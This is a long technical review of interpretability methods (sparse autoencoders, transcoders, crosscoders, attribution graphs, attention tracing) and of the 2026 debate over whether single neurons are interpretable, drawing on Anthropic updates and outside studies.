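Anthropic's team has kept using SAEs. In its June 2026 update, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson call them "a valuable tool" for characterizing behavior that matters for safety. Researchers usually find a conversation in which a model behaves worryingly, see which features are active, and then use those features to monitor other conversations or trace the behavior's causes. For this purpose, a feature only has to point to something researchers can check in another way, so the dictionary can be incomplete and its features don't have to be the model's true units.

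The update describes practical problems with SAEs. An SAE works on one token at a time, so even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. Many of these are "boring" because they concern syntax or particular words. To address this, the researchers average the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation (one message from the user or the model) and train an SAE on the averages. A turn of 500 tokens with 50 active features per token gives 25,000 activations to read, while a turn-averaged SAE with the same sparsity gives 50.

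They trained both kinds of SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model wrongly answers 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the two kinds of features in two tests. When it used the features to pick the right turn from ten, it succeeded 95 percent of the time with ordinary features and 74 percent with turn-averaged ones. Ordinary features often contain specific words from the text, which makes a turn easy to recognize. When asked which features described a turn more completely, Claude chose the turn-averaged ones 77 percent of the time. Neither test measures whether the features affect what the model does.

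## From sparse autoencoders to transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can show that a feature for Texas is active at one layer and a feature for Austin at a later one, but not how the first helped produce the second. Anthropic's team therefore began to train sparse networks that imitate what a layer does. Most of these changes added to or replaced older methods without showing they were wrong, but in one later note the team admitted it had underestimated a risk.

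### From SAEs to transcoders

An MLP layer usually sits between the SAE features of one layer and those of the next, and its neurons are nonlinear. Suppose a neuron outputs ReLU(x + y − 1), where x and y are the strengths of two features. When both are 1, the output is 1. Removing either feature makes the output 0, so each seems responsible for all of it. When both are 0.4, the output is 0 and a small change in either does nothing, although increasing both could easily switch the neuron on. There is no single correct way to divide credit between the features, and a real layer has thousands of such neurons.

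In Anthropic's January 2024 update, Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson, Adam Jermyn and Chris Olah described a way around this in a note called "Predicting Future Activations". They trained a sparse network to take in activations at one point in a model and predict activations at a later point. One version predicted the outputs of an MLP layer's neurons from their inputs. Another took the residual stream before the MLP layer as input and predicted what the layer would add to it. Researchers now call this version a transcoder. A third version, for attention layers, was at a very early stage.

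Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream along an encoder direction *e* and writes to it along a decoder direction *d*. Because the stream is a running total, the input to a later feature is a sum. Apart from what attention moves between tokens, each earlier feature contributes

strength of the earlier feature × (*d* of the earlier feature · *e* of the later feature)

The nonlinearity is now inside the features, so researchers no longer have to divide credit among the neurons between them.

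The four researchers found interpretable features with the first two versions but could not yet say confidently whether these were better or worse than SAE features. Outside groups soon took up the idea. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders for models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) combined transcoders with the outputs of attention heads, which gives an exactly linear graph for any given input.

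Transcoders superseded SAEs for tracing circuits. This could be called a walk-back, because the team later described SAEs as "suboptimal" for circuit analysis. But the team had earlier left open whether SAE features were the units a model computes with, and it has kept using SAEs for other purposes.

### Cross-layer superposition and crosscoders

A single-layer transcoder can still miss a feature that several layers build up together, which the team calls cross-layer superposition. The January 2024 update contains an early hint of it. In another of Brian Chen and Olah's one-layer models with mostly silent neurons, one neuron fired on the "it" of "it's", on "and" before a slash, and on "many" or "some" before "of". No other neuron distinguished these cases. The model still made sensible predictions in each because it combined the neuron's output with information already in the residual stream,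 so the neurons alone held only part of the representation.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) explained why models might spread features over layers. The residual stream carries each layer's output past the layers that follow, so two neighboring layers can work almost in parallel. If layer 5 writes a feature with strength 1.2 and layer 6 adds another 0.8 in the same direction, the model has one feature of strength 2, but separate dictionaries for the two layers would list two weaker features.

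Features that stay in the residual stream cause more duplication. In the note's hypothetical example, two features persist through five layers, and the model combines them into a third that is present in the last three. Separate SAEs would find 13 features (5 + 5 + 3), and many of the arrows between them would only show a feature causing itself one layer later. A crosscoder, a sparse network that reads from and writes to several layers at once, would ideally find three features.

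Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder with 18 separate SAEs on an 18-layer model. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which suggests that the layers share a lot of structure. But at large scales it needed about twice as much computing power as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Its clearest advantage was describing the whole model with far fewer active features.

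Most crosscoder features were strongest at one layer and faded, often gradually, in the layers before and after it. Cross-layer superposition would produce this pattern, but Lindsey and colleagues pointed out that it could also appear if one layer created a feature and the next merely amplified it. Later work outside Anthropic further weakens the fading as evidence of cross-layer superposition. *fmxcoders* reports that only one or two layers on average drive the activation of each standard crosscoder feature, even though the feature's output weights spread evenly across layers.

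The crosscoder was more an addition to the team's methods than a correction. It arguably narrows the claims of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, whose SAEs covered a single layer and may have captured only parts of some features. How much that matters depends on how common cross-layer superposition is, which these experiments don't establish.

### The cross-layer transcoder and its replacement model

In March 2025 the team combined the two ideas. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described the cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP output of that layer and every later one. For the third layer, the prediction is

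ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here a₁ lists the strengths of the features that read at layer 1, and D₁₃ contains the directions in which those features write to layer 3. Training minimizes the squared error over all layers plus a tanh penalty on active features. The largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million.

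Replacing the real MLP outputs with these predictions produces what the team calls a replacement model. The best replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, to keep very easy tokens from inflating the figure. The transcoder for Haiku was less accurate, with a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for the 18-layer model.

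A replacement that produces a different output from the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining it. The researchers therefore build a local version for each prompt they study. They copy the original model's attention patterns and normalization factors (numbers that rescale the residual stream) and hold them fixed. They also add the transcoder's error in each layer back as a constant. These constants, called error nodes, influence later features, but the graph doesn't show where they come from.

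The local version's output matches the original's exactly only because the researchers added the difference back in, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

### A small attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how the parts of this local model influenced each other on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The weight of an edge from one feature to another is the first feature's strength times how well its output matches the input that activates the second, summed over the layers in between. If the features belong to different tokens, attention heads carry the information between them, so the calculation also includes the heads' fixed attention patterns and what they copy.

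In a toy example, the residual stream has only two dimensions, and two features are active on the same token. "Texas" reads at layer 1 and has strength 2. For each unit of strength, it writes (0.5, 0) at layer 1 and (0.3, 0.1) at layer 2. "Say Austin" reads at layer 3 along the direction (1, 2) and fires only if its input is above 1. The token itself contributes (0.2, 0.1) to the stream, and the transcoder's error at layer 2 is (−0.1, 0.2).

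| From | To | Calculation | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | "say Austin" | 2 × (0.5 + 0.5) | 2.0 |
| token | "say Austin" | 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 | 0.4 |
| error node | "say Austin" | −0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 | 0.3 |
| "say Austin" | output "Austin" | 2.7 × 0.5 | 1.35 |
| "Texas" | output "Austin" | 2 × 0.2 | 0.4 |

The first three edges add up to 2.7, which is above the threshold, so "say Austin" fires with strength 2.7. In the last two rows, each unit of "say Austin" is assumed to raise the score of the output "Austin" by 0.5, and each unit of "Texas" is assumed to raise it directly by 0.2.

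"Texas" supplies 2.0 of the 2.7, so its share of the indirect path is 1.0. Adding the direct edge brings its total contribution to 1.4 points. But if we remove "Texas", the input to "say Austin" falls to 0.7, that feature becomes inactive, and the output loses 1.75 points. The edges show how much each feature contributed on this prompt, but they don't always predict what would happen if something changed. This is one reason the team tests its graphs by changing features in the original model.

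An attribution graph can have millions of edges. The researchers keep only the nodes that most influence the output, which typically preserves 80 percent of the explained behavior with a tenth of the nodes. They then group similar features by hand.

### What the graphs explained

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had one path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and another directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Since the prompt still mentioned Dallas, this is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step.

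The published cases are successes. By the researchers' own estimate, the graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The failures had several causes:

- When the team garbled a request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.
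- A graph shows only active features, but sometimes what matters is that one feature has silenced another. Haiku appears to have features for being unable to answer, which familiar names suppress.
- Features were often too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

Intervention tests also have limits. A direct edge between two features is almost certain to pass, because the experiment measures the same fixed connection used to build the graph. The effects further downstream are the informative part of the test. One layer after a change, the local replacement model and the original model responded fairly similarly, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

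The cross-layer design has its own drawback, since merging features can hide how they interact. On a prompt asking for the country that goes with Copenhagen, a graph built from single-layer transcoders contained seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at layer 1, which made the graph much easier to read. But the single-layer graph also had Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other. The merged graph hides this, so it misrepresents the original model if the model works that way.

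Lindsey and colleagues called the method a stepping stone and expected that cross-layer transcoders would not be the best long-term abstraction. The team's later changes to the method were therefore often ones it had announced.

### The missing attention patterns

Because the first graphs held attention patterns fixed, they could show what information moved between tokens but not why the model had moved it. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". The team had explained this behavior, called induction, much better in very small models, where an attention head attends to the token that followed the current word last time. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that their new method could be seen as "a kind of regression" here.

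Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap in July. A head decides where to attend by computing a score for each pair of tokens, using the residual stream at the token doing the attending (the query) and at the token it might attend to (the key). If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

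score = q₁Wk₁ + q₁Wk₂ + q₂Wk₁ + q₂Wk₂ + …

The q's are the features at the query, the k's are those at the key, and W is the head's QK matrix. Fifty active features on each side give 2,500 pairs, which the researchers sort by size. They also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph to find which heads to examine.

In the Sally example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only in the input to these heads, Haiku stopped repeating the name and suggested common names for aunts instead.

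The method also confirmed a guess from March that, in multiple-choice questions, heads find the right option through "correct answer" features. When the researchers moved these features to a wrong option, the model chose that option. Haiku's way of checking whether a banana is yellow was unexpected. Some heads attend to "banana" when the stated color fits and others when it doesn't, and Haiku doesn't seem to work out the banana's color first and then compare. The same heads help to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

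To get these results, the team gave up the linear paths through MLP layers that transcoders had provided. The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two transcoder features, so the researchers couldn't easily tell which heads had carried an edge. They went back to SAEs on the residual stream of every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. They warned that the resulting nonlinear paths through MLP layers might be hard to interpret or apply only to one prompt.

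Calling this a partial walk-back of the choice of transcoders would stretch the term, because the trade-off is still open. The team had tried two alternatives, both of which left larger errors, and it didn't withdraw its reasons for preferring transcoders in MLP layers. It also withdrew nothing about attention, because it had already said in the March article that the missing attention patterns made some graphs essentially useless. The July method superseded the first graphs where attention matters, but it still doesn't automatically show why a head ignored other tokens. That can be just as important, since tokens compete for a head's attention.

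### The 2021 framework restated

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* explained induction in small models. In 2021, the team had no way to extract features from superposition, so it described attention heads through the eigenvalues of their matrices. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that stays on the same line, and a negative eigenvalue reverses the vector.

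To recognize a head that copies tokens, the team looked at the eigenvalues of the matrix that maps input tokens, through the head's OV circuit, to output token scores. Suppose there are only two tokens. If each raises its own score by 3 and the other's by 1, the head mostly copies, and its eigenvalues, 4 and 2, are both positive. If each instead raises its own score by 1 and the other's by 3, the eigenvalues are 4 and −2.

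In Anthropic's July 2025 update, Olah restated these ideas in terms of features. A copying head turns each feature X into "say X", a feature that makes the model produce X. A previous-token head turns X into "the previous token was X". An induction head also copies, but its QK circuit matches a current token X with an earlier token that came right after X. Token embeddings act as simple features in early layers, and the output directions for tokens act as "say" features in late ones, so the old test covered only a small part of how heads map features to other features.

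This is a reinterpretation, since the heads do what the team said they did in 2021. It can also be seen as a narrowing, because Olah notes that tokens work as a stand-in for features especially in small models, so in a large model the eigenvalues may miss most of what a head copies. The eigenvalues can also mislead in small cases. If two tokens each raise their own score by 1, but the second also raises the first's by 5, both eigenvalues are 1. Yet after the second token the head strongly favors the first, which a map of features would show immediately.

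Olah's note describes what the maps should look like but contains no new measurements. The Sally example fits these descriptions only loosely, because Haiku's attention heads matched on the idea of an aunt's or uncle's name, which is broader than an exact repeat of the preceding word.

### Right output, wrong mechanism

The most serious revision came a week after the attention article. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) constructed an example in which a transcoder predicts a layer's output by a different method from the one the layer uses. Of the switch to transcoders, Olah wrote that "we underappreciated what a radical change this was". An SAE only has to describe what the activations contain, even if clumsily. Using a transcoder also implies a claim about how the layer works, and that claim can be false even when every feature is easy to interpret and the error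 is low.

The layer in the toy model computes the absolute value of each input number, with two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

On ordinary sparse data, a transcoder learns almost exactly these neurons. Olah then added a repeated input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. When this input made up 5 percent of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature, with no counterpart in the layer itself, that detected the input and produced the whole answer at once.

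The sparsity penalty leads the transcoder to memorize the repeated input, because the layer's own method needs three active features for that input and memorizing it needs only one. In Olah's experiments, how strongly the transcoder memorized the input depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the penalty.

The difference shows up when the input changes slightly. Suppose that near the repeated input only the memorized feature is active, and that it writes its activation, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), to all three positions.

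| Input | Layer's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0.9) | (1, 1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |

Each output of the layer depends on one input, but every output of this simplified transcoder depends on all three, so a graph built from the transcoder would show connections that don't exist in the layer.

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, penalizes this difference. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Matching the transcoder's Jacobian to that of the layer removed the memorized feature, although some other features remained slightly off. A perfect match may not be desirable in real models, where Olah expects superposition to add small, meaningless entries to the table.

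This is a partial walk-back of the January 2024 note, which had presented easier circuit analysis as a major benefit without mentioning that the circuits might be the wrong ones. The benefit remains, but only where the transcoder has learned the model's own mechanism. Olah's admission supports this reading. He took nothing back from the crosscoder note, which had already warned that its causal descriptions would probably differ from the model's, or from *Circuit Tracing*, which had a section on the same danger.

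A toy model shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how often it does, and Olah asked readers to treat the claims with low confidence. Outside researchers have since found a related fault in the cross-layer design. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a small logical model whose true circuit is known to show that these transcoders can rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, which keeps the output the same but removes the intermediate steps.

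In the Dallas example, the path through Texas is, if anything, more credible, because it appeared despite the transcoder's tendency to flatten such chains. The direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" is less certain, because the transcoder could have introduced that kind of shortcut itself.

The team kept using attribution graphs. In Anthropic's August 2025 update, Isaac Kauvar used one to study why Haiku, told to be a preschool student, says it doesn't know the square root of 27. The graph linked the role to features for children speaking, and linked those features to "I don't know". Tripling one of the child features made the model answer a question about its age with "I'm 5 years old!" This confirms how the feature affects the output, but it's a weaker test of the path in the graph.

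### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

The team also looked for a better method than transcoders. In July 2025, *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, described a method whose units are linear transforms, only a few of which are active on any input. Unlike a transcoder feature, which always writes in the same direction, a linear transform can write in different directions depending on the input.

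The absolute-value example shows why this might help. When the first three inputs are positive, the layer leaves them unchanged. A single transform that does the same would handle the repeated input with one active unit, as the memorized feature does, but it would also correctly map (1, 1, 0.9) to itself. A transform could therefore be both sparse and faithful here, whereas the transcoder could only be one or the other.

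After publishing the note, the team learned of a very similar design in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) and added a comparison to the page. The design expands a layer into tens of thousands of specialized sublayers. Oldfield, Im and colleagues argue that methods that make individual neurons sparse, such as transcoders, fail to reproduce the original layer faithfully and significantly worsen the model's predictions.

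So far, the new method looks more like a proposal than a replacement for transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues called their results incomplete, and the team was still studying features from a cross-layer transcoder in May 2026. The proposal doesn't retract the team's earlier claims, but the search for an alternative confirms that the team took the weaknesses of transcoders seriously.

### Shared features across languages

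In the last of these follow-ups, the team checked one of its findings and kept it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* had reported that Haiku uses many of the same features for a text and its translation, especially in its middle layers, and a larger share than in a smaller model. The team measured this overlap by dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If each version activates 60 features and 40 are the same, the overlap is 40/80, or 0.5.

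In Anthropic's September 2025 update, Jermyn and Wes Gurnee reported that the overlap increases with text length. That could mean the measure was picking up accidental activations, or features unrelated to meaning, such as those for position in the text. It could also mean that the model builds a fuller representation as it processes more text, which Jermyn and Gurnee thought more likely from the start.

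To find out, they compared the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, and then the last ones. The last sentences overlapped more, and length alone shouldn't explain this because sentences don't get longer on average through a paragraph. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. Features for position would have raised the overlap in both cases, so this control is fairly convincing. But it doesn't distinguish a deeper understanding of the last sentence from topic features that stay active after earlier sentences.

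The original conclusion stands, and comparisons between models on the same texts should be unaffected. The result slightly narrows the meaning of the overlap scores, because each one now needs to be reported with the length of the text.

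## The second look at single neurons and at complete explanation as a goal

Anthropic's team trained sparse autoencoders and transcoders because it thought single neurons mixed too many concepts to be interpretable. It wanted interpretable units because it hoped to explain a model's mechanisms completely. In 2026, researchers inside and outside the company challenged that view of neurons, and in December the team announced that it had shifted its focus away from complete explanation over the previous year.

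### Softmax Linear Units

Before the team started using dictionary learning, it tried to make neurons easier to interpret. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage and colleagues replaced a transformer's usual nonlinear function with SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's input by its share in a softmax over the layer. A softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, with nearly all of the total going to the largest numbers.

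Suppose a layer has three neurons. If one has an input of 4 and the others 0, that neuron outputs about 3.9. If two have an input of 4 and the third 0, those two each output only about 2. A model that spreads a concept over several neurons gets weaker activations, so training should favor giving each concept its own neuron.

In blind tests, people could make sense of more neurons in SoLU models than in ordinary ones. But the models performed worse until the researchers added a normalization step after SoLU, which can amplify small activations again. Elhage and colleagues suspected that SoLU made some features easier to read by hiding others in those small activations.

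Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn returned to SoLU in Anthropic's April 2024 update, writing that it "wasn't the right approach to that specific problem" but giving no reasons. They made the remark while announcing a working group on more interpretable architectures, so they had given up on SoLU but not on building models that are easier to interpret.

### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether researchers need dictionaries to trace circuits. It used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and a standard grammar test. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has".

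To test a circuit, they set every neuron outside it to its average activation. Suppose the full model scores the right verb 5 points above the wrong one, and this gap shrinks to 1 point when every neuron is set to its average. If the gap is 4.8 points with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages. If the circuit is complete, the gap should fall to about 1 point.

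Neurons had looked bad in earlier comparisons partly because researchers measured the MLP layer's output, after a matrix has mixed the neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations before that matrix, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. SAE features still did somewhat better until Arora's team also changed how it scored each neuron's importance. The new scoring method freezes the model's nonlinear parts, much as an attribution graph does. With it, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE features.

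This result provides little evidence for or against superposition. All 200 neurons could serve unrelated functions on other inputs, and the grammar test wouldn't reveal it. Superposition also predicts that a model will spread a feature over several neurons, so it is compatible with the model needing 200 neurons to handle singular and plural.

The researchers then repeated the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Anthropic's team had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations changed the model's answer as expected for every group except "state". On most of 50 similar questions, a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

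The intermediate step through Texas therefore also appears in another model, without a transcoder that could have introduced it. But this account covers only 9 percent of the selected neurons, a subset the researchers chose because it was easy to interpret. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better ways of grouping them. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by searching for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviors.

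*Circuit Tracing* found in 2025 that neurons were worse than transcoders, both at rebuilding a layer's output and at preserving the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship program, got the same result on Google's Gemma 3 4B when they kept the most active neurons and deleted the rest. But when they trained one linear map to adjust the remaining neurons' output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders. The neurons were still worse at rebuilding the layer's output, so some of what transcoders reconstruct seems to matter little to the model's predictions. The study narrows the 2025 finding to neurons without such an adjustment.

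Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In the late layers of most of the 13 transcoders they studied, these copies made up roughly half or more of all feature activations. They argue that these are the only features with a stable counterpart in the original layer, but their own counts make this less clear for large transcoders. Neuron copies made up 78 percent of the features that recurred across training runs in the smallest transcoder they compared, but 48 percent in the largest, which had about a million features.

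Transcoders did outperform single neurons on two-word phrases. The researchers tested 1,500 phrases and found that the best transcoder feature for a phrase fired on it in 75.6 percent of cases, while the best neuron did so in almost none. The model may represent these phrases with combinations of neurons, as superposition would predict. The transcoder may also have memorized common phrases that the layer itself handles word by word, the kind of fault Olah demonstrated in his toy model of unfaithful transcoders.

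### What makes a neuron fire and what it writes

In the April 2024 update, Olah and three colleagues suggested that features have "a dual nature", as representations when viewed from the input and as actions when viewed from the output. They proposed training SAEs to find features that are sparse in both respects. In a quick test on a one-layer model, the resulting features looked about as good as ordinary ones.

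The same distinction applies to neurons and is central to Shone and Dunlap's case for studying them. Most claims that neurons are polysemantic concern what makes them fire. A neuron can fire on thousands of different inputs, but it always adds its activation times the same vector to the residual stream.

In many current models, that activation is the product of two readings of the input, one of which passes through a gate. If the gate's reading is 3 and the other is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If the gate's reading is −3 and the other is still 2, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only about −0.3. If the gate's reading is 3 and the other is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron writes the opposite vector. Researchers therefore often treat the two signs, or poles, of a neuron as separate units.

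Shone and Dunlap's main example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", but someone who looked only at the inputs might call it polysemantic. An automatic description of the neuron, written from the text that activates it, doesn't mention the name.

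Shone and Dunlap interpreted neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic's team had introduced earlier in 2026. The lens averages the effects of small changes over many positions in text to estimate which words a direction in the residual stream makes more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

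The figure counts cases, not neurons, and it depends on the lens. A contribution related to sentence structure or position may not correspond to any word, so the lens could miss it. In Anthropic's October 2026 update, Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey reported that some positions in the text add a lot of noise to the lens's average, and described a version of the lens that filters out most of that noise.

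Even if the 1 percent figure were exact, it would leave one kind of superposition possible. A neuron that fires on two unrelated inputs and produces the same output for both is merging them, which is reasonable if both require the same response. But that output could also be wrong for one of the inputs and harmless because other neurons outweigh it. The team had found this kind of error in its study of interference weights. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to check whether the neuron's output helps with each input.

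Shone and Dunlap tested two other objections to neurons. The first was that representations change from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The second was that models spread facts over many neurons. This turned out to be true. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. This is evidence against the idea that models pack unrelated things together arbitrarily, though related features may still share neurons.

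In Part 2 of their work, Shone and Dunlap used neurons for safety tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, and they steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find behaviors that researchers had hidden in models through further training. These tests support the use of neurons whether or not superposition exists.

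### Cammarata's rereading of the early evidence

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the original evidence for superposition, including some of Cammarata's own. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah had found a circuit in the vision network Inception v1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit that would show a feature being stored and recovered this way.

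Cammarata also retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent of those in the retrained network's last layer were. The result vindicates the general idea behind SoLU, that architecture affects how readable neurons are, although the changes were designed to help deep layers learn.

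Cammarata then trained versions of the improved network over a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons caused polysemanticity, the smaller versions should have had more polysemantic neurons. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars, while a larger network had separate neurons for different kinds of car. This is the essay's most direct evidence against superposition, because it tests what the hypothesis predicts. The result may not carry over to language models, which handle far more rare features than an image classifier does. In the 2022 toy models, superposition appeared only when features were rare.

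For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The two results come from very different models, and Cammarata also had better tools.

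The 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are considered. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the essay a working hypothesis. Counting each pole separately also makes the result look cleaner, because a neuron with one job for positive activations and an unrelated one for negative activations counts as two clean units.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A determined reader who saw only the trained neuron could link almost any two concepts by such a chain. The explanation is much more convincing when researchers have watched the neuron change during training, because superposition gives no reason for the uses to appear in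 that order.

In November, Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire published more detailed measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons per layer. When they kept only the 320 most strongly activated neurons and set the other 92.2 percent to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9 percent.

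The researchers also had AI agents describe each neuron and then tested the descriptions. A judge model used them to distinguish text that activated a neuron from random text, with 95 percent accuracy. This test is easy because random text rarely resembles what activates a neuron. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that the test could repair.

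Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, but conceded that some are genuinely polysemantic. Their descriptions of neurons worked best for the strongest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same limit using a version of the sorting test Anthropic's team introduced in 2024. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations, but clearly harder when the examples came from the full range of activations.

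It is therefore important to know what the weak activations do, but the average loss can't show this. A feature that matters on one token in a million hardly affects the average, even if deleting weak activations destroys the feature completely. Elhage and colleagues had suspected that weak activations in SoLU models contained hidden features, and Olah's "dark matter" would consist of such rare features. Superposition also requires sparse activity, so finding it isn't evidence against the superposition hypothesis.

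### The test on 23 models

On November 28, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that Goodfire's sparsity figures all came from one model. The group tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token for loss to rise by no more than Goodfire's 2.9 percent.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons. The number needed rose with model size in all four families of dense models, which have ordinary MLP layers without experts.

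| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase may come from the limit itself. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a 2.9 percent rise allows them less absolute error. This would make the test slightly stricter for them, but that seems unlikely to explain a 20-fold increase.

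The group also examined Goodfire's model, which has a shared expert that works on every token in addition to the experts that the router chooses. Goodfire had left the shared expert intact. Counting its neurons raises the share of active neurons that the model keeps under Goodfire's rule from 7.8 percent to about 18 percent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12 percent.

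In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. When the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

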